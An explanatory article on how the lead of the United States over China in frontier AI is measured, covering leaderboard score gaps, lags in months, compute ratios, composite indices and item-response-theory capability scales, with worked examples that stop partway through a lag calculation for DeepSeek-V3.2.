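# How a country's lead in frontier AI is estimated

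## What a national lead in frontier AI means

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and since early 2025 governments, research groups and journalists have published widely differing estimates of the gap between them. In April 2026 Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, wrote in its *AI Index Report 2026* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead on a popular leaderboard. On 1 May the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the strongest Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier.

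These statements can both be true because they concern different quantities. Stanford HAI compared two scores on the same date. CAISI counted the months since an American model first performed as well as the Chinese one. Others use "lead" to mean an advantage in the chips, money and researchers a country can use.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to do things like answer questions and write code. A *frontier model* is, roughly, one of the best there is. People disagree on a more exact definition, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects several. Some governments set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and place legal requirements on models above it. Other definitions cover only models capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The Frontier AI Safety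 Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, define frontier models relative to others, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

The relative definition is the useful one for measuring a lead. It defines a frontier model as one at or near the highest general capability that any model has reached by a given date. A compute threshold can mislead badly here. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the American company xAI used nearly ninety times as many operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1, released four weeks earlier. The two models scored about the same on Epoch's scale of general capability.

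Most evidence about capability comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers give to different models to compare their results. The tasks may be competition math problems, bugs in real software for the model to fix, or computer-security puzzles.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. A *closed model* is available only through its developer, usually in an app or through paid access. Most top American models are closed and many top Chinese ones are open-weight, as Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives. Writers can therefore easily confuse the gap between open-weight and closed models with the gap between Chinese and American ones. For example, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a November 2026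 article in Tom's Hardware, opens with Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, but later gives the same figure as the gap between Chinese and Western models.

Using the gap between open-weight and closed models to estimate the gap between Chinese and American models can change the result. Alibaba, a Chinese company, sells access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights, and OpenAI, an American company, has released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed frontier models by an average of four months since January 2026. It found an average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models, but that average goes back to 2023, so some of the difference may come from the time periods covered.

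A *reasoning model* generates a chain of intermediate steps before giving a final answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

An *export control* is a legal restriction on selling particular goods or technology to foreign buyers. The American controls of October 2022 and 2023 restrict exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train models and run them for users.

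### Score gap, lag and resource gap

A *score gap* is the difference between the two countries' best models on one scale at one date. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November 2026 the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The gap was 18 points, or 28 per cent of the American score. Stanford HAI's 2.7 per cent dates from eight months earlier and comes from a different scale, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show how much the gap changed. A score gap also doesn't measure time, so nobody can work out from 18 points alone whether Chinese developers need two months or two years to catch up.

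The *backward-looking lag* is the number of months since the leading country first had a model as good as the trailing country's current best. For example, CAISI judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

Dividing the score gap by the rate at which the frontier is rising gives a rough lag. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier on its capability scale has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gap of seven points is then six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one. So when progress speeds up everywhere, the score gap can widen while the lag in months stays the same, and someone who watches only the scores may mistake this for a Chinese slowdown.

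The *forward-looking lag* is the time the trailing country will need to reach the leader's present level. People often forecast it without noticing that they are making a forecast. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours reported in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. It advised readers to expect whatever worries them about today's most powerful American AI to come from China about six months later. This holds only if Chinese developers make the same progress as fast as the Americans did. They could be quicker, because a follower already knows which methods work, or slower, because they have fewer chips. Past lags are also a loose guide, since the Chinese lag on Epoch's scale has ranged from four to fourteen months since 2023.

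A *resource gap* is the difference between countries in what goes into AI development, usually measured in computing power. Published ratios differ because they compare different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States an advantage of about nine to one over China. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (from the newsletter ChinaTalk) gives roughly sixteen to one for the top laboratories of each country. Parrack's ratio between one leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart is about 3.5 to one.

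None of these ratios converts directly into a lead in months. Extra chips help less once researchers are already running many experiments at the same time, and Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. ChinaTalk cites a calculation by the think tank IFP that the sixteen-fold advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, nearly twice the average that Epoch observes. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

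Money is also a resource. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

### Whose lead the figures describe

A score gap or a lag normally compares only the best model that each country has released, so it leaves out several things that people associate with leadership in AI.

The strength of a national lead depends partly on its depth, meaning how many strong laboratories the country has besides its best one. In March 2026, on the leaderboard that Stanford HAI used, four American companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) each had a model rated above the best Chinese one. If Anthropic, then in first place, had shut down, the American lead would have shrunk only a little. A country with one outstanding laboratory and no other strong ones could have the same score gap but a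 far more fragile lead. Counting notable models captures some of this depth. Business Today reported from the AI Index that American developers produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers produced 30.

The CAISI and Epoch AI estimates also leave out unreleased models, since CAISI compares models that the public can use and Epoch AI dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are a personal estimate that outsiders have no good way to check. It is clearer that holding models back makes the published American lead too small. If every American company delayed its new models for an extra three months of safety testing, the published lead would shrink by about three months, even if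 no Chinese model had improved.

The quality of a country's best model also doesn't measure how widely people use its AI. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level general AI than about efficient models, adoption across the economy, and robots and vehicles. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. According to 80,000 Hours, though, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users.

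### Composite national indices

Some researchers have tried to combine all of this into one number. Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, scored the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4 out of 100. They rated each country on seven dimensions, scaling every indicator between a fixed minimum and maximum so that scores would stay comparable as new data came in. They then added up the seven ratings, using weights based partly on expert judgment.

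| Dimension | Maximum points | United States | China | US minus China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 | +1.0 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 | +3.6 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 9.98 | +2.9 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.03 | 8.72 | +0.3 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.15 | 6.91 | +0.2 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 | +3.6 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 |
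| Total | 100 | 68.1 | 59.4 | +8.7 |

Technical performance, the dimension that includes frontier models, accounts for 2.9 points of the 8.7-point US lead over China in the index. Policy and governance accounts for more. China leads by the same 2.9 points in social impact, which reflects things like AI in mobile payments and the number of industrial robots, so removing technical performance and social impact from the index would leave the US lead almost unchanged.

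The result depends heavily on how the index is weighted. The same data would put the United States ahead by 86 points to 67 if the index measured only technical performance, and China ahead by 70 to 41 if it measured only social impact. Li and Yin also support their technical scores with a count of notable models (40 American and 15 Chinese in 2024), which is closer to a measure of a country's depth than of its best model. They acknowledge that the index does not fully capture the surge of new models in 2024.

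These totals can differ widely between indexes. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators and lets visitors change the weights. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* gave the scores as 78.6 for the United States and 36.95 for China. China's score is less than half the American score on this tool but 87 per cent of it in Li and Yin's index. Stanford HAI also declared the performance gap effectively closed.

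An index of this kind may help a government see whether its weakness lies in training, investment or regulation. It is a poor guide to how good a country's best model is, because a new law or more industrial robots can raise the country's score without any change in its models. The components can also favour different countries. According to Business Today's figures from the AI Index, China accounted for 74.2 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, while the United States had more than twenty times China's disclosed private investment in 2025. That ratio probably overstates the difference, because much Chinese funding comes through the state.

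Political arguments also mix different measures, though without any arithmetic. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes how talk of China "catching up" draws on talent, electricity, data and adoption. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese laboratories are limited by a shortage of advanced chips.

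### Why the size of the lead matters

American officials want to use export controls to preserve the lead, so estimates of it inform decisions about which chips companies may sell, but do not determine them. Chan puts Chinese models "several months or more" behind and concludes that controls have slowed China in the near term but have also pushed it to build its own chip industry. Chan favors keeping the controls selective. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), puts the lag at six to eight months and wants to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power because they still depend on it to stay that close.

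People also cite the lead in arguments about how fast AI should advance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, but holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump rejects a slowdown on the grounds that the United States must not lose its lead. Parrack argues that months are the wrong measure and that the advantage in compute is large enough to allow a slowdown. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a longer lead before any slowdown how long a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

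## Leaderboard scores and percentage gaps

Stanford HAI's 2.7 per cent comes from Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Later in 2026, two other public rankings showed gaps of 3 per cent (LiveBench, in October) and 28 per cent (the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in late November). American companies pulled ahead that autumn, but the three rankings also calculate their scores differently.

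### How Arena turns votes into a percentage

A visitor to Arena asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model, with a method similar to the Elo system for ranking chess players. A win raises a model's rating, and a win over a strong opponent raises it more. The difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. If the difference is d points, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

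1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes, and a model 400 points ahead should win about 91 per cent.

Stanford HAI reported that in March 2026 the best American model on Arena was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of 1,464. Putting 39 into the formula gives 55.6 per cent, so about 56 of every hundred visitors who compare the two models should prefer Claude.

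The 56 per cent is a prediction about what people will choose, but the 2.7 per cent has no such meaning because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing its predictions, since the formula uses only the differences between ratings. The two ratings would then be 2,503 and 2,464, and the gap would be 1.6 per cent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 8.4 per cent. The percentage also depends slightly on which score one divides by. Stanford HAI gives the gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 per cent in another. Dividing the 49-point gap by the higher score gives the first figure, and dividing by the lower score gives the second.

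The expected share of votes is a better way to follow the gap over time.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Difference in points | Difference in per cent | Expected American share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4, about 1,320 | ChatGLM-6B, below 1,000 | more than 320 | more than 32% | more than 86% |
| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
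| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The ratings come from Stanford HAI, except the Chinese one for 2023, which Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune. In less than two years the best Chinese model went from losing almost nine comparisons in ten to winning about half. The difference in February 2025 was so small that distinguishing it from chance would take nearly 20,000 votes between the two models. The gap then widened slightly.

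The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes the gap as falling from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026. The 2023 figures are differences in test scores. For example, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) attributes the 17.5 to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 2.7 per cent is an Arena percentage, so subtracting it from the 2023 figures gives a meaningless number.

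A split of 56 to 44 may also understate how much two models differ on difficult tasks. Arena's visitors choose the questions, and if someone asks for a recipe or a polite email, both models will probably do well and the visitor will vote based on taste. Two models could split those votes almost evenly even if only one of them could repair a large piece of software.

### Style and private testing

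Some voters favor long or neatly formatted answers regardless of quality. Stanford HAI used Arena's "style control" ratings, which adjust statistically for features like these, so the 39 points are unlikely to come mainly from longer answers or more bullet points. The adjustment probably can't remove every effect of taste, such as a preference for a confident tone.

Private testing is harder to correct for. According to Stanford HAI, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argues that developers may be able to test several versions of a model on Arena before any appears on the public leaderboard. If a developer then publishes only the version with the best rating, that rating is partly due to luck.

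Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each receives 1,000 votes against opponents with well-established ratings. By a rough calculation, chance would typically push each version's rating up or down by about 11 points. The luckiest of the ten would on average be rated about 17 points too high, which is more than 40 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

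Once the chosen version is public, new visitors vote on it and its rating drifts back from this lucky high toward its true level. A leaderboard is therefore most misleading in the first days after a release, when journalists are also most likely to quote it.

If the ten versions aren't equally good, however, the developer keeps a real advantage from choosing the one that Arena's visitors like best. Singh and colleagues also found that developers have unequal access to Arena's data, and that using more of this data improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. Some of a model's rating may therefore reflect how well its developer knows Arena's voters. In 2025, critics similarly accused Meta of using specialized versions of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings, which Meta disputed.

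None of this changes the gap between the two countries if American and Chinese developers benefit equally. If the large American companies test more versions or see more of the data, the 39 points overstate the American lead.

### LiveBench and the effect of a ceiling

LiveBench doesn't depend on voters' taste, because its questions have answers that a grader can check. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and, unlike Arena's, have a meaningful zero. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, used them in a report on 5 October 2026. According to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* in The Straits Times, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is about 3 per cent of either score. Lea put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year.

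LiveBench scores cannot exceed 100, so the gaps between good models' scores shrink as they approach that limit. Testers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. If we treat LiveBench scores as percentages of correct answers, Anthropic's model got 16.6 per cent of the questions wrong and DeepSeek's got 18.9 per cent wrong. DeepSeek's model therefore made 14 per cent more mistakes, although the gap between the two scores is 3 per cent.

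A common statistical model of tests assumes that a fixed difference in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, however hard the test is. The odds are about 5.0 to 1 for Anthropic's model and 4.3 to 1 for DeepSeek's, so the factor is 1.17. The table shows the score gap that the same factor would produce on harder and easier tests.

| Score of the trailing model | Score of the leading model | Difference in points | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
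|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.6 | 2.6 | 12% |
| 50 | 53.9 | 3.9 | 7% |
| 81.1 (actual) | 83.4 (actual) | 2.3 | 3% |
| 95 | 95.7 | 0.7 | 0.7% |

The percentage gap can therefore fall just because all models are getting better at the same test. That probably doesn't explain most of the drop Lea saw. For the gap to shrink from 9 per cent to 3 per cent in this way, the leading American score would have had to double between May and October, from about 42 to 83.4. DeepSeek's new model probably did close much of the distance on the kinds of questions in LiveBench.

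Even so, the model ranked only sixth in the world on LiveBench in September, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Lea also cautioned that such rankings shift.

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, rose from about 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent during 2025. A test like this will show the United States and China almost level even if one country's models are much better at harder programming.

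### How Artificial Analysis changed its tests

Artificial Analysis deals with saturation by regularly replacing the tests in its Intelligence Index. The current version, as Artificial Analysis describes it, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories that count equally:

- Knowledge work, such as business projects that require a model to read many files and produce finished documents
- Coding, such as changes to open-source software
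- Science, such as research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer
- General knowledge, including a test that lowers a model's score for making up facts

The tests are mostly in English, so the index may miss some of what Chinese models do well in Chinese. The grading and scaling of AA-Briefcase, the largest knowledge-work test, which counts for 15 per cent of the index, could also affect the national gap. Artificial Analysis uses three AI judges from different developers so that no judge can consistently favor its own developer's models, but all three developers are American. It also converts the test's Elo ratings by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a small part of the index has the same arbitrary zero that makes Arena percentages meaningless.

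A saturated test narrows the gap in a weighted average. If two models both score 95 on a test that counts for 10 per cent of the index, the test adds 9.5 points to each model's total and nothing to the difference between them. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests with harder ones in January 2026, and that the best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below.

On that version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) showed a fairly small gap at the end of April, with the best open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After another revision in June and several new models, the gap was three points on 17 July, when Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) scored Moonshot's new Kimi K3 at 57 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.

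Artificial Analysis (2026) then overhauled the index in steps. On 4 September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that the best models had saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and a test on long documents. It also doubled the weight of held-out tests, whose questions or answers are private, to 40 per cent, because developers can't easily tune their models to tests they haven't seen. Three days later it added harder command-line tasks and raised the weight of private tests to 45 per cent. Version 5.0 followed in October, with new tests of coding and science. By November, the firm had removed or changed every test in the July index.

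Individual models' scores show how much the scale moved. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 53 on 7 September. It scores 50 on version 5.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The drop was much larger for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese model that can run on a good home computer. Its score was 52 in August, according to Willison (2026), and had fallen to 20 by late November, according to Tom's Hardware.

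### New tests or new models?

By late November, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the index was 18 points, up from three in mid-July. Some of the increase came from the new tests and some from new models. We can partly separate these effects by looking for cases where only the tests or only the models changed.

| Models | Version of the index | American score | Chinese score | Difference |
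|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | 4.1 (July) | 61 | 57 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | 4.3.2 (autumn) | 51 | 44 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5.0 | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5.0 | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The July scores in the first row come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the autumn scores in the second row come from the firm's *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*. Both rows cover the same models, so the three extra points come entirely from changes in the tests and how the firm graded them.

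The tests in the lower half of the table are almost the same throughout, apart from a small correction to the grading of one test in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three points behind Fable 5.1, which was one of the two best models in the world in September. Replacing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 adds 15 points to the gap, so most of the November gap reflects better American models. Tom's Hardware found that the best models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

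This doesn't give an exact split, because Moonshot also released a new model in the meantime. To measure how much version 5.0 alone widened the gap, we would need Kimi K3's score on it at full effort (the setting at which the model reasons longest before answering). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* gives only the score at low effort, which is 17, down from 34 on version 4.3.2. Fable 5.1's best score fell only from 53 to 50 over roughly the same period. The comparison is imperfect, because models at low effort may do especially badly on long tasks, but it suggests that version 5.0 lowered Kimi K3's score more than those of the best American models, and that some of Moonshot's progress with K3.1 Pro made up for that difference.

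New tests favor American models partly because removing saturated tests exposes differences that were already there. Chinese developers might also have tuned their models more heavily to public tests, in which case giving private tests more weight would lower their scores. Kimi K3 is some evidence against this. When it came out in July, it ranked second in the world on AA-Briefcase, a private test, only slightly behind Fable 5.

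It is also possible that the new tests measure different skills, such as working for hours without help, and that American developers have concentrated on these. Tom's Hardware points to AA-Omniscience, which lowers scores for made-up facts, as a newly added benchmark on which Chinese models did worse. But Artificial Analysis added that test in January and raised its weight only from 12 to 15 per cent in September, so it can't account for much of the change.

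The index may also understate what American models can do. Anthropic's safety filters block some requests to its strongest models. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, a weaker Anthropic model answered about 8 per cent of the tasks in its place, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Counting those answers is the right way to measure how useful the product is, but it probably makes the score a little too low as a measure of how advanced American AI is.

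These revisions also make it hard to track the gap over time. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs with their index scores, warns that comparing scores from different versions mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models. Converting the 18 points into a lag in months would require version 5.0 scores for older American models. At the start of November, Raschka found version 5.0 scores for only 15 of the 87 gallery models with a page at Artificial Analysis.

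### Who runs the test

Developers usually publish their own benchmark results when they release a model, and they choose which tests to include. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Counting wins on Moonshot's list would put Kimi K3 slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis put it two points behind.

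*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research program SPAR, used data on 447 models from three sources to calculate the gap between the best American and Chinese models in three ways. The results for March 2026 ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, an almost fivefold difference. Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7 per cent, from the same month, falls within this range.

SPAR also compared developers' own scores with independent ones in 194 cases where both existed for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). This could happen without cheating if developers run their models with more computing power or with instructions that suit the test better.

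American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in how much higher their self-reported scores were. The p-value was 0.29, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large 29 per cent of the time. With only 194 cases, SPAR could have missed a small difference, but its data do not support the idea that Chinese developers exaggerate more.

If both countries' developers inflate their scores by about the same amount, comparing two self-reported scores should be roughly fair. But comparing one country's self-reported score with the other's independent score would typically shift the gap by about five points, which is more than the whole American lead on some of SPAR's measures.

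## Capability indices and the lag in months

Leaderboard scores are hard to convert into months, because testers keep replacing the tests and don't run most older models on the new ones. To find out when an American model first performed as well as today's best Chinese model, researchers need one scale for models released years apart and evaluated on different tests. CAISI and Epoch AI each build such a scale with *item response theory* (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

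### How item response theory works

CAISI treats an AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. The model has an ability, θ, and the task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Each extra 1.1 of ability triples the odds, so the model has a 75 per cent chance if its ability is 1.1 above the difficulty and a 90 per cent chance if it is 2.2 above.

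CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, because neither can be observed directly. It records which models solved which tasks, then uses software to search for the abilities and difficulties that would make those results most likely.

A small example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose model A solves half the tasks on an easy test and model B solves 75 per cent of them. B's ability is then 1.1 above A's. B also takes a harder test and solves 25 per cent of it, so those tasks are 1.1 above B's ability and 2.2 above A's. Model C takes only the harder test and solves half of it. C's ability must be 2.2 above A's, and the formula predicts that C would solve 90 per cent of the easy test. (The example treats all the tasks on a test as equally hard, whereas CAISI estimates a difficulty for each one.)

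CAISI rescales its published scores so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should have a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

This one-parameter form of IRT assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well, but some tasks probably depend more on luck than others. CAISI also gives its five domains equal weight, so math, which has three of the nine benchmarks, counts as much as abstract reasoning, which has one.

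### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, since published results usually give one overall score rather than a list of solved tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

A whole benchmark needs a second number besides its difficulty. If all its tasks are about equally hard, a slightly better model may suddenly solve most of them. If it mixes easy and hard tasks, scores rise gradually as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore gives each benchmark a slope, α, as well as a difficulty, D. A model with capability C should get a score of

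σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4: WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles).

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

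If the best Chinese model has an ECI of 140 and the best American one has 150, the Chinese model will trail by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI. Both results come from the same ten-point difference in capability, so someone who saw only one of them could easily misjudge the gap. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, ten points are about eight and a half months of American progress.

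Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. It uses only benchmark scores, so a model's country and release date do not affect its result. The calculation starts from a very wide range of possible capabilities for each model and narrows it to the values that fit the scores. Epoch publishes the average of the remaining values with a 90 per cent interval. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, since scores close to 0 or 100 are of little use for estimating capability.

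The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures other models against them. To make the points easier to interpret, Epoch compared them with the *time horizon*, which the testing organization METR uses to measure the longest tasks a model can manage. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. When the index launched, five extra points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the frontier's horizon would double about every four months, which is also the rate scaling01 gives for software tasks.

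### What the method assumes

IRT gives each model a single ability score, so it works badly for a model that is excellent at one kind of task and mediocre at another, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to take first place on Code Arena: Frontend, where people judge models' web-design code, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. But it solved only about 39 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level math problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent.

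Even if Tier 4 had a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, that difference would equal 12 or 13 ECI points, or almost eleven months. Overall, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was less than five points behind Fable 5. The lag was therefore zero for web design and close to a year for hard math. The web-design result doesn't count toward the ECI, because Epoch's formula requires scores between 0 and 1 and Epoch leaves out tests with Elo-style ratings.

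Epoch deals with some of this by publishing separate indices for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general calculation and re-estimates the models' capabilities from the scores in one domain.

The method also assumes that testers ran the models in comparable ways. CAISI runs every model itself and controls how much text each one may process on a task and what software it can use. Epoch combines its own tests with independent leaderboards and developers' reports, which may use very different settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21 per cent of academic articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. *On Kimi K3* (2026) notes that all of Kimi K3's benchmark scores came from its maximum effort setting, at which it typically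 used far more text than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol did on similar tests.

SPAR found that developers' own scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones. By a rough calculation, adding five percentage points on every benchmark would raise a model near the middle of the scale by about 2.5 ECI points if the benchmarks were as shallow as WeirdML, and by about 1 if they were as steep as ARC-AGI. That corresponds to between one and two months. The lag would change only if one country's scores came from developers more often than the other's.

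Missing results can also bias the index. IRT can tolerate many of them, but it works best when the reasons a score is missing are unrelated to how well the model would have done, and developers tend to publish favorable results. Epoch reduces this bias by including its own tests and independent leaderboards regardless of the results. Some models have no score at all. Epoch's data for an analysis that ended on 28 May 2026 included no ECI for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had just called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. If V4 Pro was better than the Chinese models with scores, Epoch's figures made China look further behind than it was.

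The ECI probably understates the lag somewhat because it uses many public benchmarks. Epoch cites some evidence that developers who publish their weights tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than others do. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

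Despite these weaknesses, IRT can compare models that have no tests in common, which simpler averages can't. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure every past model on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. Tests hard enough for a 2026 model leave most 2023 models close to zero. IRT can still compare the two generations, as long as enough models in between connect them through shared tests.

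### Epoch's seven-month average

An Epoch AI analysis with data up to December 2025 found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It also found that every frontier model since 2023 was American.

To calculate the average lag, Epoch took the best Chinese model available on each day, worked out how long ago the American frontier had last been at that level, and averaged the results over all the days. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal, a margin of about 26 days of progress at the recent pace. The maximum of 14 months comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

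Averaging the lag over days gives a higher figure than measuring it only when a new Chinese model comes out, because the lag grows by a day every day between Chinese releases and drops when a better Chinese model appears. Journalists usually ask about the lag just after a major Chinese release, when it is smallest.

### Working out one lag

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Epoch gave it an ECI of 144.60 and had these scores for American models:

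| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 144.03 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 144.92 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 146.76 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 147.42 |
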